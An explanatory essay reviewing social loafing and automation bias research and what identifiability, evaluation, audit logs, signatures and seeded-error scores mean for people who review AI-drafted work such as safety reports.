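# Identifiability, evaluation and named sign-off as remedies for loafing among reviewers

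## Why shared checking can weaken effort, and what the proposed remedies change

Suppose an AI system drafts a safety report that three managers must approve before it goes to a regulator. The first manager skims the draft, knowing that two colleagues will read it after her. The second sees that the first has approved it and reads only the summary. The third sees two approvals and adds his own. A wrong figure on page 30 reaches the regulator because each manager relied on the others to read the report closely.

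Social loafing is the drop in effort when people pool their work instead of doing the same task individually. Psychologists have found it in clapping and rope pulling, and also in watching a screen for brief flashes and checking a document for errors. Studies from 1981 onward found that the loss largely disappears when someone can trace each person's output and judge it against a standard. Organisations now apply a form of this idea to reviewers, who check work produced by another person or a system before it takes effect. They keep logs, ask for signatures or give each reviewer an accuracy score. How much such a measure can help depends on why the checking was poor.

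### How a group loses effort

Social loafing is a loss of motivation, in which each person tries less hard. Groups can also lose effort through poor coordination. Three people on a rope may waste some of their force by pulling at slightly different moments, even though each pulls as hard as possible. The managers would have the same problem if all three read the first half of the report with care and ran out of time for the annexes. Assigning each of them different pages would solve it. In the shouting experiments of 1979, researchers separated the two kinds of loss by having people shout alone in the belief that others were shouting with them.

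Loafing also depends on how a group combines its work. In collective work, people merge their contributions into one product, as when the managers send their corrections to an assistant who compiles a single list. In coactive work, people work side by side but their contributions stay separate, as when each manager hands in a separate list. Three approvals on one document fall between the two, because the names are separate but don't show who found which error, or who looked for any.

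Identifiability means that someone can trace an output to the person who produced it. Evaluation potential means that a supervisor, a co-worker or the person who did the work could also judge that output. Judging requires a standard, which may be the right answer, other people's results or the person's own earlier results. This standard is usually hard to establish for checking. If a manager checks a report and lists four errors, a supervisor knows whose list it is but can't tell whether four is a good result unless she knows how many errors the report contained.

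People also hold back when they believe their own effort will not change the group's result, a belief psychologists call dispensability. This belief can be quite accurate. If *n* checkers work independently and each spots a fault with probability *p*, at least one will spot it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of inspectors who each have a 70% chance. At least one of two will spot the fault 91% of the time, and at least one of three 97.3%. The first inspector therefore adds 70 percentage points, the second 21 and the third only about 6. So a third manager is right to suspect that close reading will rarely make a difference, provided the other two did read closely.

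If all three managers reason this way and each one's chance of catching the error falls from 70% to 33%, together they will catch it about 70% of the time, no more often than one careful reader would. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on supervising AI systems that write software, makes the related argument that shallow review is a rational choice, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

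Real checkers are seldom independent, because they know that someone else is doing the same job. That knowledge does not always make them lazier, since some people work harder in company and some make up for a colleague they think is weak. Cymek ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in teams of two, one inspecting after the other. When the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked, Cymek found no sign of loafing. The teams searched for longer and found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the earlier marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors but found about as many targets, and the teams still outperformed people working alone.

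The managers' situation is closer to the second experiment, since each can see the earlier approvals. The earlier checker's reliability also seems to matter. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek reviews, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

### Deferring to a machine without any group

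A reviewer working alone can also check badly. One cause is automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of checking the evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automation did not flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows automated advice that the available evidence contradicts.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka asked whether people miss unflagged problems because of the automation or because monitoring is tedious. Eighty students each sat alone at a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could fail but the gauges and map were always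 accurate. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Any response, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the monitor's six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screen. Students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The monitor helped on some events and did harm on others, so an organisation that looked only at the total would not have noticed the harm.

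Social loafing in the strict sense cannot explain this result, because the students did not pool their work and the computer recorded each student's responses separately. Nor can a belief that the monitor was infallible, since students put its reliability at about 81% on average, below the true figure of 94%. The two groups also reported equal effort. Students who agreed more strongly that the monitor had let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered those questions after the task, however, so the feeling may have been an excuse for the errors as much as a cause. In a follow-up with two-person crews, Skitka found that adding a second person did not help.

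Professionals working alone also defer to machines, but selectively. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, and a list beside the work identified each answer as correct or incorrect, so checking took almost no effort. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and others that an AI system had. When the work deserved an 8, teachers' own marks were an estimated 0.30 points further from the fair mark under the AI label than under the human label, a 22% larger gap. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. If teachers had only been saving effort when a machine was involved, they should have let generous errors stand as often as harsh ones.

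In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) proposed the term "algorithmic loafing" for mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to analyse them. They suggested that repeatedly seeing correct recommendations causes it, and tested their ideas on 239 people making decisions in a criminal justice setting. Different ways of making the decisions more transparent mostly left accuracy unchanged. When the machine was wrong, however, people in whom the researchers had induced algorithmic loafing did poorly, while people who saw only explanations were better at overriding the mistakes.

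The term "loafing" is a useful reminder that deference can involve a loss of effort, but it assumes that the person has stopped trying, which is hard to establish. A reviewer may work conscientiously and still defer because they believe the machine knows better. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people's existing attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of how well they reviewed its suggestions, with sceptics catching errors more reliably. The accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference, which counts against the theory that a run of correct answers causes the problem. In *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on teams that include AI, the effect of AI on effort varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, also dispute the assumption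 that an AI teammate necessarily causes people to disengage.

The right remedy depends on why checking is weak. Making reviewers identifiable gives them a reason to try harder, but it may do little for a reviewer who is already trying and trusts the machine too much. It may also add little for a lone reviewer, who is often identifiable already.

### What a log, a signature and a score each supply

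An audit log is a stored record of who saw, changed or approved what, and when. If the company kept one, the log could show that the third manager had the report open for only 40 seconds. That would make him identifiable, and in such an extreme case it might be enough to embarrass him. But the log contains no standard for judging how well someone checked, and careful and careless reviewers can leave the same record.

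In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred, and students had to uncover them piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record the area searched and the time taken. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks were correct for three-quarters of the session, and then five defects went unmarked. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet the two groups had uncovered about the same share of each board, taken about the same time and reported similar effort, so a complete log of mouse movements would have given a supervisor no grounds for suspicion.

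Cymek and colleagues think that the students with the robot looked without taking in what they saw. The experiment was small, and the difference in detection passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The experiment also can't separate social loafing from automation bias, because the group working alone never saw any marks that could have made them less careful. This hardly affects the value of a log, since activity records would miss either kind of lapse. Counts of how much work passes through review have the same weakness. Practitioners already describe AI systems that produce large amounts of code with human approval steps still in place, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that the amount of code doesn't show how deeply people reviewed it, how many defects they missed or whether they ever changed a verdict.

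An attestation is a statement, signed or acknowledged by a named person, that they checked the work or are responsible for it. This promise may well make the signer more careful, particularly if they could lose a licence or a job for breaking it. But an attestation doesn't measure the checking, and the signature looks the same whether the signer spent an hour on the report or a minute. It can lead to a judgment of the checking only if someone later finds an error and traces it to the signer.

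In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that a record of how a judgment arose cannot establish whether anyone has taken responsibility for it. Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, answer challenges and correct mistakes. This position paper does not test whether such checkpoints improve checking. Still, a requirement to explain lets a colleague ask the third manager why the figure on page 30 is right and hear whether he knows, which a signature alone does not. Ye also warns that when people are named, blame may settle on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the result.

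With accuracy feedback, a reviewer learns how many errors he or she caught, missed or wrongly reported. This provides both identifiability and a standard, so it is the only one of these remedies that creates full evaluation potential by itself. It is also the most demanding, because somebody has to know the right answers. One solution is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and measure what share of them each reviewer detects. The company could put five into the draft report, tell each manager privately how many he or she found, and remove them before release. Airport security services already insert fake threat images into baggage X-rays, which Cymek describes as a way of making very rare targets less rare.

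Such a score has to penalize false alarms, or a manager could get a perfect score by querying every figure in the report. The seeded errors should also resemble the mistakes the AI system really makes, since a reviewer who is good at spotting planted typos may still miss a plausible but invented statistic.

This kind of feedback could in principle help reviewers who defer out of trust as well as those who loaf. A manager who learns that she approved three wrong figures learns something about both her own checking and the machine. Extra pay doesn't give her that information, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus made no meaningful difference to how well people reviewed the AI's suggestions.

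## The cheering experiments of 1979 and 1981

The idea that identifiability restores effort comes from experiments in which students shouted as loudly as they could. Shouting worked well as a task because it needs no training, takes more effort the louder it is, and can be measured with a sound meter. The experimenters had to show that groups fell short because people tried less rather than because they got in one another's way.

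### Separating lost effort from lost coordination

In the nineteenth century Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, but eight people together managed only 248 kg, less than four times as much. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues repeated the test with blindfolded participants, while assistants only pretended to pull on the same rope. Participants who believed that one other person was pulling exerted 90% of their solo force, and those who believed that more people were pulling exerted about 85%.

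Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, pointed out a weakness in this design. Anyone who was not pulling stood and watched, so a person pulling alone had the largest audience. Perhaps people pulling alone tried harder because of the audience, and pulling with others had no effect on effort.

In their first experiment, Latané and colleagues seated male students at Ohio State University in a semicircle, six at a time, and asked them to clap or cheer for five seconds. Output per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six. The drop did not prove that anyone was loafing, because sound waves partly cancel each other, voices point in different directions and people are loudest at different moments.

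The second experiment removed those problems. Another 36 male students, again in groups of six, put on blindfolds and headphones. The experimenters said they were studying how sensory feedback affects the noise people make. Before each trial, a recorded voice announced who was to shout and counted down from three. The headphones then played five seconds of six people shouting at 90 decibels, so nobody could hear the others or even themselves.

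On some trials the experimenters switched one student's headphones to a separate track of the tape. That student was told that one other person, or all six, would shout, while the other five were told that only that student would. The student therefore shouted alone but believed others were shouting too, an arrangement Latané and colleagues called a pseudogroup. Since there was nobody to coordinate with, any drop in loudness had to come from reduced effort. The blindfolds also kept the audience the same however many people took part, because only the experimenters could see who was shouting.

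Students shouting alone produced an average sound pressure of 9.22 dynes per square centimetre. They produced 82% of that when they believed one other person was shouting, and 74% when they believed five others were. In real groups, output per person was 66% of the solo level in pairs and 36% in groups of six.

Students wearing the headphones could not tell a real group from a pseudogroup, so the difference between the two sets of figures is a fair estimate of the loss from poor coordination. Reduced effort accounts for 18 of the 34 missing percentage points in pairs and 26 of the 64 in groups of six. Latané and colleagues concluded that loafing and poor coordination each caused half the loss, which fits the pairs well but slightly overstates loafing's share in the larger groups.

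Most of the drop in effort came with the first companion, and four more people reduced effort by only another eight points. Latané and colleagues explained this with a theory that the pressure of a request divides among the people who receive it, with each extra person making less difference than the one before. If checking worked the same way, adding a second approver to a report would reduce each person's effort more than adding a third or fourth. However, the experiment covered only three group sizes, so it is weak evidence that the effect of each added person keeps shrinking.

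Latané and colleagues considered three explanations for why people held back. Participants may have expected the others to slack and seen no reason to work hard for them. They may instead have aimed for a noise that was merely loud enough, which is easier to reach with help, but Latané and colleagues doubted this because the experimenters kept telling everyone to shout as loudly as possible. The third explanation was that individual scores disappear in a group, so a lazy member can escape blame and a hard-working one can't get full credit. If a group of *n* people shares the credit equally, each member gets only 1/*n* of the reward for his or her own effort, or a sixth in a group of six. Students who knew they would also shout alone had a further reason to save their effort for the trials on which someone could tell how loud they were.

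If this account is right, people should work equally hard in groups of any size as long as their individual output remains identifiable. The 1979 experiments did not test this prediction.

When a student shouted in a pseudogroup, the sound meter recorded only that student's voice, so the experimenters knew exactly how loud the student had been. The students held back because they believed their individual loudness couldn't be identified. So a company that secretly recorded how long each manager spent on a report could trace their work without giving any of them a reason to read more closely.

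### Adding individual microphones

Williams, Harkins and Latané tested the prediction in 1981. Shepperd (1993) describes their first experiment in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, a review of research on why people hold back in groups. Participants again wore blindfolds and headsets in a soundproof room, and the experimenters gave the same cover story about sensory feedback. In the first part, participants always shouted alone, but on some trials they believed that one or five others were shouting with them. They shouted less on those trials, as participants had in 1979.

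The experimenters then gave each person a microphone and explained that they could now identify how loudly he or she shouted on every trial. With the microphones, participants shouted equally loudly whether they believed they were alone, in a pair or in a group of six.

The microphones did not change the size of the supposed group. One voice among six still made the same contribution to the total, so people had as much reason as before to think their own effort dispensable. But the microphones always came second, after people had practised and had time to wonder what the experimenters were looking for. Equal loudness is also ambiguous by itself, because the group shouts could have grown louder or the solo shouts quieter, once people no longer had any reason to save energy for them.

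The second experiment in the 1981 paper compared outputs that were always identifiable, never identifiable, or identifiable only when a person shouted alone. The last arrangement is the usual one in studies of loafing.

| What people believed about their output | Effort when shouting alone | Effort when supposedly shouting with others |
|---|---|---|
| Always identifiable | High | High |
| Never identifiable | Low | Low |
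| Identifiable only when alone | High | Low |

A person who joins a group gains company and loses identifiability, so an ordinary comparison between solo and group work changes both at once. The first two rows separate these changes. People kept up their effort in company when they remained identifiable, but not when they were alone and unidentifiable. Effort differed between solo and group work only in the third row, where working together also made people unidentifiable.

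The people in the second row, who shouted alone, matter most for a reviewer who works without colleagues. Simms and Nichols, in *Social Loafing*, a review of the literature, report that participants produced less, even when working alone, if the experimenters had told them that their output could not be measured. Simms and Nichols call this loafing, but strictly speaking it is not, because these people made a weak effort whether alone or in company.

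An organisation that looks for loafing by comparing lone reviewers with teams could therefore find no difference and conclude that shared checking does no harm, even though both were checking badly.

Giving the safety report to one manager instead of three would not be enough either. Everyone would know who had approved it, but if nobody could tell how closely she had read it, she would be in much the same position as the solitary student whose shouts went unmeasured. The comparison is imperfect, because a manager may take pride in her work or fear what will happen if an error comes to light, and a shouting student has little reason for either. Still, the result suggests that a sole reviewer does not become careful simply because there is nobody else to rely on. It is also evidence that dispensability does not fully explain weak effort, since a person who shouts alone is responsible for all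 of the noise.

### From shouting to checking

Psychologists call shouting a maximising task because success depends on how much a person produces, whereas success in checking depends on accuracy. A student who learns that the microphone is on can shout louder at once, but a reviewer who resolves to try harder may read page 30 and still miss the wrong figure, much as Cymek and colleagues' students overlooked defects on circuit boards they had searched. Contributions also combine differently, since a second voice adds to the noise but a second reviewer who spots the same mistake as the first does not add to the number found.

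Loafing also occurs in tasks other than shouting, including mental ones. Kerr and Bruun (1981), in *Ringelmann Revisited*, studied it in people pumping air, and Shepperd lists experiments on solving mazes and watching for visual signals. The early study closest to reviewing is from 1977, in which Petty, Harkins and colleagues had people evaluate poems and editorials. According to Latané and colleagues, participants felt they put in less mental effort as one of several unidentifiable evaluators than when they alone were responsible. This result is about perceived effort, so it does not show whether their judgments got worse.

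The cheering experiments were also unusually undemanding. Each student in the second 1979 experiment shouted 24 times, for five seconds at a time, and nobody suffered if a shout was weak. A professional reviewer may work for hours. Simms and Nichols describe an experiment by Hoeksema-van Orden (1998) in which tired people, including some who worked for 20 hours without sleep, were more prone to loafing. This suggests that short sessions may understate the problem. They could also overstate the benefit of the microphones, because a reminder that someone is measuring may affect people more in the first few minutes than after six months in a job.

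Latané and colleagues cited Soviet agriculture to argue that loafing has large effects outside the laboratory. Peasants' private plots took up less than 1% of the country's farmland but produced 21% of the value of its farm output. However, families could use what they grew on these plots as they saw fit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of identifiability from that of ownership. Latané and colleagues also gave a counterexample, the Israeli kibbutz, where people farmed collectively too. In 1963, kibbutz cows gave 21% more milk than cows elsewhere in Israel.

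Laboratory experiments also suggest that people can work hard in a group without individual measurement. In an experiment by Shepperd and Wright (1989), people listed uses for an object, either individually or as anonymous members of a group. Group members normally produced fewer ideas, but they matched the individuals when the experimenters promised that a good group result would excuse everyone from a tedious memory exercise. Williams (1981) found something similar at a secretarial school. Students typed more slowly when the experimenters pooled their results with those of randomly chosen classmates, but tended to type faster than students working alone when the others were friends they had picked themselves. So identifiability was enough to remove loafing in the cheering experiments, but other things can remove it too. Three managers who care deeply about the safety of the product might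 read the whole report even if nobody could trace their corrections.

The cheering experiments also leave unclear why the microphones worked. Everyone did the same simple task, and the meter gave each shout a number, so an experimenter could compare one person's loudness with another's or with the same person's earlier attempts. Participants who learned that their shouts were identifiable therefore had every reason to think that someone could judge them too. They may have tried harder because they were identifiable or because they might be judged. Harkins and his colleagues separated these explanations only in later experiments.

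## Harkins's experiments on whether output can be judged

Testing whether identifiability alone restores effort requires a task in which the experimenter can know who produced a result without being able to tell how good it is. Stephen Harkins, one of the psychologists behind the cheering experiments, had people list uses for everyday objects. For a knife, a person might list opening letters and spreading butter, and the score is the number of uses listed.

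### Identifiable but not comparable

In 1985 Harkins and Jackson had people in groups of four each list uses for an object. Some believed the experimenter could identify their lists, while others believed the lists would be pooled. Rauzi (1988), in *The moderating effects of evaluation apprehension and group goals on social loafing*, explains that Harkins and Jackson also varied whether people thought their output could be compared with that of their co-workers. Comparison is easy when everyone has the same object. If one person has a knife and her neighbour has a brick, nobody can say whether 20 uses for the knife is better than 15 for the brick.

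| What people believed about their lists | Comparable with co-workers' lists | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | High output | Low output |
| Pooled | Low output | Low output |

People with identifiable lists produced more than people with pooled lists, but only when they thought the lists could be compared. When they thought comparison was impossible, they loafed even though the experimenter could trace every list to its author. Comparability alone did not prevent loafing either, since a judge who can't tell who wrote each list can't praise or blame anyone for it.

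The microphones in the 1981 study probably restored effort because they allowed each person's output to be compared with others' as well as identified. Most work that organisations ask people to review is less uniform than shouting. One manager's report may be short and clean while another's is long and full of mistakes.

### Company and evaluation

Loafing research also seemed to contradict older work on social facilitation, the study of how people perform in front of others. Psychologists have studied this since the 1890s, and they found that company tends to improve performance on simple or well-practised tasks and harm it on difficult ones. Shouting is a very simple task, so the students in the 1979 study should have shouted louder when they believed they had company, but they shouted less loudly.

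Facilitation and loafing experiments compared different things. In a facilitation experiment, people work alone or beside a companion, and the experimenter can see what each person has done. The companion is another person who might judge the work. In a loafing experiment, the results of people working in a group are combined into a total, so the experimenter can no longer judge each person's work.

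Harkins (1987) combined both kinds of comparison in one design, crossing working alone or side by side with evaluation or no evaluation. He ran it once with a task of listing uses and once with a vigilance task, in which people watch for signals and report them.

On both tasks, people did better when someone could judge their individual results. They also did better working side by side than working alone. Groups therefore lose effort when joining them means that nobody can judge the individual any more, not because of company itself. The two effects added up, so people did worst when they worked alone and unjudged, as many sole reviewers do. The vigilance result also extends the evidence beyond shouting and listing, because spotting signals is a simple form of checking.

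The benefit of working beside someone is less certain than the benefit of being evaluated. Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016), in *Social Facilitation*, a review of the field, point out that Harkins's design did not hold evaluation constant. When a participant worked alone, the experimenter could compare her only with earlier participants. When she worked beside someone, the experimenter could also compare the two of them, the participant could compare herself with her neighbour, and the neighbour could judge her. Some of the apparent benefit of working beside someone may therefore have come from the extra evaluation.

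This objection does not apply to the people who believed that nobody could judge them, and they too did better in company. But few other experiments can confirm this result, because researchers have rarely managed to remove evaluation. In 96 of the 241 facilitation studies that Bond and Titus reviewed in 1983, the experimenter sat in the room with the person who was supposedly alone. By 1993, according to Seitchik and colleagues, only four published experiments had measured the performance of people led to believe that nobody would ever judge it, and Harkins had run two of them.

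### People who can judge themselves

People can judge their own work, just as an experimenter can, and may try harder because they want to know how they compare. Whether they can make that judgment depends on what they know.

Seitchik and Harkins (2014), in *The Effects of Nonconscious and Conscious Goals on Performance*, describe what the experimenter and the participant each know in an ordinary loafing experiment. The experimenter has a standard, because he knows how many uses other participants have listed, but he can't tell which list belongs to whom. The participant knows fairly accurately how many uses she has listed, but not whether 20 is a good result. Judging her performance requires both her count and a standard, so the experimenter can judge it if the lists are identifiable, and she could judge it herself if she were told how others did.

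Szymanski and Harkins tested self-evaluation in 1987 with a social standard, meaning other people's results. People who could compare themselves with that standard outperformed people with no means of evaluation, even though the experimenter could not judge them. In 1988 Harkins and Szymanski used an objective standard, the actual number of signals in a vigilance task. To judge themselves, people had to keep count as they watched. They did, and performed as well as people whom the experimenter could judge.

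Harkins, White and Utman (2000), in *The Role of Internal and External Sources of Evaluation*, measured the effect of simply mentioning a number. Participants had ten minutes to list uses for a knife. The experimenters told one group only to do their best. They told a second group, as a point of interest, that people in earlier research had managed 40 uses. They gave a third group the same figure and told them to strive for it. Half of each group believed that the experimenter could judge their lists.

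| Instruction | Average number of uses, experimenter could judge | Average number of uses, experimenter could not judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 31.3 | 19.3 |
| Others have managed 40 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Strive for 40 | 39.3 | 32.1 |

Among people whom the experimenter could not judge, a passing remark that others had come up with 40 uses raised output from 19.3 uses to 30.2, even though nobody else would know how close they had come to 40. They did almost as well as people who had no number to aim at but expected the experimenter to count their uses.

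Seitchik and Harkins later found the same pattern with 12 minutes for the task and about 14 students in each condition. A small change in procedure was enough to produce it. Every student worked alone in a cubicle and was told that the researchers would eventually use the sheets to see how people had performed. For half the students, the experimenter came in at the end, counted the uses and put the sheet in an envelope with the others. The other half put their own sheets in the envelope before opening the door. Among students who had only been asked to do their best, those expecting the count listed 27.5 uses and the others 15.5. When the experimenter mentioned the figure of 40 without asking anyone to strive for it, the gap shrank, with 30.0 uses against 27.7.

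Seitchik and Harkins call the larger gap a loafing effect, although only the sheets of paper ever formed a group.

### Why the experimenter's judgment added nothing

In the 1987 experiments, people who could judge their own output and knew the experimenter could judge it too did no better than people with only one of these judges. The table above shows the same pattern. People with neither judge listed 19.3 uses. Knowing that others had managed 40 added 10.9 uses, and the experimenter's evaluation added 12. If the two effects simply added up, people with both would have listed about 42 uses, but they listed 32.9.

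Exhaustion can't explain the shortfall, because people listed 39.3 when the experimenter judged them and urged them to strive for 40. A more plausible explanation is that self-evaluation requires only a respectable effort. Harkins and colleagues argued that people wanted to learn something about their ability and feel reassured by it, and that doing their best was enough for this. When people expect an experimenter to judge their work, concern for his opinion replaces curiosity about their own ability, so the two motives don't combine to increase effort.

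Szymanski, Garczynski and Harkins (2000), in *The Contribution of the Potential for Evaluation to Coaction Effects*, found that people also performed better when a co-worker could evaluate them. Adding self-evaluation brought no further gain, just as with the experimenter. But people whom both the experimenter and a co-worker could judge outperformed people with either judge alone. This is evidence against the possibility that people have a fixed idea of a decent effort and stop there, however many judges they have, because effort could still rise when the additional judge was another person.

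Self-evaluation also motivates people less when the work gets harder. When asked to strive for 40 uses, people whom the experimenter could judge almost reached the target, while people who could judge only themselves averaged 32.1. In *The potency of the potential for experimenter and self-evaluation*, Harkins (2000) made a vigilance task harder by doubling the number of signals people had to count. People who could judge only themselves did worse than those whom the experimenter could judge, although the two groups had done equally well in 1988. Harkins concluded that people are less willing to work hard for their own evaluation than for someone else's, at least on simple tasks like these.

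For reviewers, this suggests that a private score may be enough to prompt a reasonable effort but too weak to sustain a tedious search through a long document. However, Harkins's participants had to do the counting themselves. A reviewer who receives a finished score does not, so her motivation to judge herself might survive a heavier load. The experiments were also short. Seitchik and colleagues suggest, without citing evidence, that self-evaluation might keep people going for longer than outside evaluation does, in which case an organisation might want less outside evaluation.

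The choice of standard matters as well. In a further experiment, Seitchik and Harkins asked some students to strive for 28 uses and others to strive for 45. With the target of 45, students listed an average of 37.2 uses if the experimenter could judge them and 29.8 if he could not. With the target of 28, they listed 27.9 and 27.1. Students were plainly capable of more than 28, but they stopped when they had done what the experimenter asked. (Both of these papers by Seitchik and Harkins's group also concern other influences on effort, and the figures here leave out students whom the experimenters had exposed to words about achievement.)

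### Judging only the group's result

All these experiments are about judging one person's output. Members of a group might also care about the group's output, even if nobody can separate their contributions. In most loafing experiments they can't learn much from that output, because they don't know what a good group result would be.

In 1989 Harkins and Szymanski ran two experiments in which they gave groups a standard for their joint result. One used a maximising task and the other an optimising task, in which accuracy counts. The standard eliminated loafing in both. Individual contributions remained pooled, so nobody could have singled out a member for doing badly.

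Identifying individuals is therefore unnecessary if the people sharing the work can see how well they did together. A team of reviewers might check more carefully if it learned that it had missed three of the last ten errors, even if no one knew who had missed them. The optimising task makes this more plausible because, like careful review, it depends on accuracy.

Rauzi's own experiment gives some support. Eighty students worked in groups of four, listing uses for objects in two timed periods. Rauzi varied whether their output could be evaluated and whether the group had a goal. Groups with either a goal or evaluation produced more than groups with neither. But Rauzi questioned whether the students had felt the pressure of evaluation and whether the comparison group had loafed. The result is therefore weak evidence about why people worked harder.

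A group standard may not be as good as an individual one when people are tired. In one experiment in Hoeksema-van Orden's study of sleepless students, *Social loafing under fatigue*, everyone worked in groups, and the researchers publicly announced either the group's result alone or each member's result. Performance deteriorated less when the individual results were public. Every group received some feedback, so we can't conclude that group feedback was useless. Public individual results may have helped because they also let co-workers judge one another.

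### A reviewer whose missed errors nobody counts

Harkins's experiments suggest that evaluation requires both an output that can be traced to its source and a standard to judge it against. Either one alone does little to reduce loafing. When the result being evaluated is a group's, the output needs to be traceable only to the group.

People can have reasons to try hard other than being evaluated. Harkins and Petty found in 1982 that people did not loaf on tasks they considered difficult, or when they thought their contribution was unique, even though nobody could identify their output. The only toxicologist on a review panel may read the toxicology chapter closely because they think their contribution is unique.

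A company might log a manager's approvals of AI-drafted safety reports without counting the errors she misses. Her supervisor can then trace her approvals and corrections but has no standard to judge them by. The manager is in the same position as Harkins and Jackson's participants whose lists could be identified but not compared. Those participants worked no harder than people whose lists were pooled.

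The manager can't easily judge her own work either. A student listing uses for a knife knows how long her list is and needs only a number to compare it with. The manager knows how many errors she corrected but not how many she missed. If she found *h* of the *N* errors in a report, her detection rate is *h*/*N*, but neither she nor her supervisor knows *N*. Her past record doesn't help much, because a month with fewer corrections may mean that she was less careful or that the AI system had improved.

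An ordinary loafing experiment has a standard for judging output, but the experimenter can't apply it to anyone. Here somebody would have to create the standard. The company could plant errors, or it could make the managers' work comparable by having two of them check the same report without seeing each other's corrections. If one found nine errors and the other found three, the second would have to explain the difference.

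Two independent lists can be used to estimate *N*, the total number of errors in the report. Suppose one manager finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists. If the second manager is equally likely to spot errors the first found and errors the first missed, then *c*/*a* should roughly equal *b*/*N*, which gives *N* ≈ *ab*/*c*. With lists of six and eight errors and four in common, the report contained about 12, so the first manager caught about half of them and the second about two-thirds. The estimate will usually be too low, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot and appear on neither list.

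A log without any such count may still create evaluation potential for speed. It shows how many reports each manager approved and how long she took, so a supervisor can compare managers on speed but not on care. Harkins and his colleagues did not test what people do when an experimenter can judge only one of two competing aspects of their work. But their participants did what the experimenter asked, even stopping at 28 uses when they could have listed more. If the company praises managers for clearing the queue, the log may well encourage them to approve reports faster.

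## When identified people still hold back or do worse

Counting each manager's missed errors would give all three a reason to read the safety report closely. But the company needs only one of them to catch the wrong figure on page 30, and each manager knows it. Psychologists have found that people in this position hold back even when their contributions are identifiable. They have also found that people do worse on some tasks when someone can judge their performance.

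### Free riding in plain view

Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested whether people try less when the group can succeed without them. In the shouting experiments, the group's result was the sum of everyone's noise. Kerr and Bruun compared this kind of task with two others, in which a single member determines the result.

| Type of task | What decides the group's result | Who can ease off without changing it | Example in reviewing |
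|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Nobody | Three managers look for errors on different pages |
| Disjunctive | The best member | Weaker members | Three managers read the same page, and one needs to spot the error |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Stronger members | The report goes out when the slowest manager has finished |

In the first experiment, 189 students of high or low ability worked in groups of two, four or eight. Ability had opposite effects on effort in disjunctive tasks, where the best score counts, and conjunctive tasks, where the worst score counts. *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory* (Shepperd and Taylor, 1999) describes this result for pairs who had to blow air and who believed that one partner was better at it. The stronger partners worked harder when the better score counted, and the weaker partners worked harder when the poorer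 score counted, so both worked harder when they thought the result depended on them.

Kerr and Bruun also expected people to try less in larger groups, where someone else is more likely to have the best or worst score. Their first experiment did not show this, which they blamed on a flaw in their procedure. After correcting it, they ran a second experiment with 73 people, and effort fell as the groups grew on both disjunctive and conjunctive tasks. Everyone was fully identifiable at every group size, so Kerr and Bruun called the loss free riding rather than social loafing. A third experiment, with 108 people, gave broadly similar results. The evidence for the effect of ability is stronger than the evidence for the effect of group size, which appeared only after they corrected the procedure.

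These results seem to conflict with the 1981 experiment in which microphones restored effort in supposed groups of six, but the tasks differed. A person who shouts louder always adds at least a little to the total, whereas a weaker member of a disjunctive group may add nothing, even if the experimenter can see her score.

Checking the same document is a disjunctive task, because one reviewer's success is enough. If one reviewer spots an error with probability *p* and the other, working independently, spots it with probability *q*, the first adds *p*(1 − *q*) to the pair's chance of success. Suppose a junior reviewer catches half of all errors and a senior colleague catches 90%. Together they catch 95%, so the senior reviewer adds 45 percentage points and the junior only 5, even if both work equally hard. If the other checker is an AI system that the junior reviewer believes catches 99% of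 errors, he will conclude that his own reading adds half a percentage point.

A slow, inexpert reader has a second reason to skim. If the report can't go out until everyone approves it, she holds up her colleagues, who are waiting for her to finish and hardly need her to find errors.

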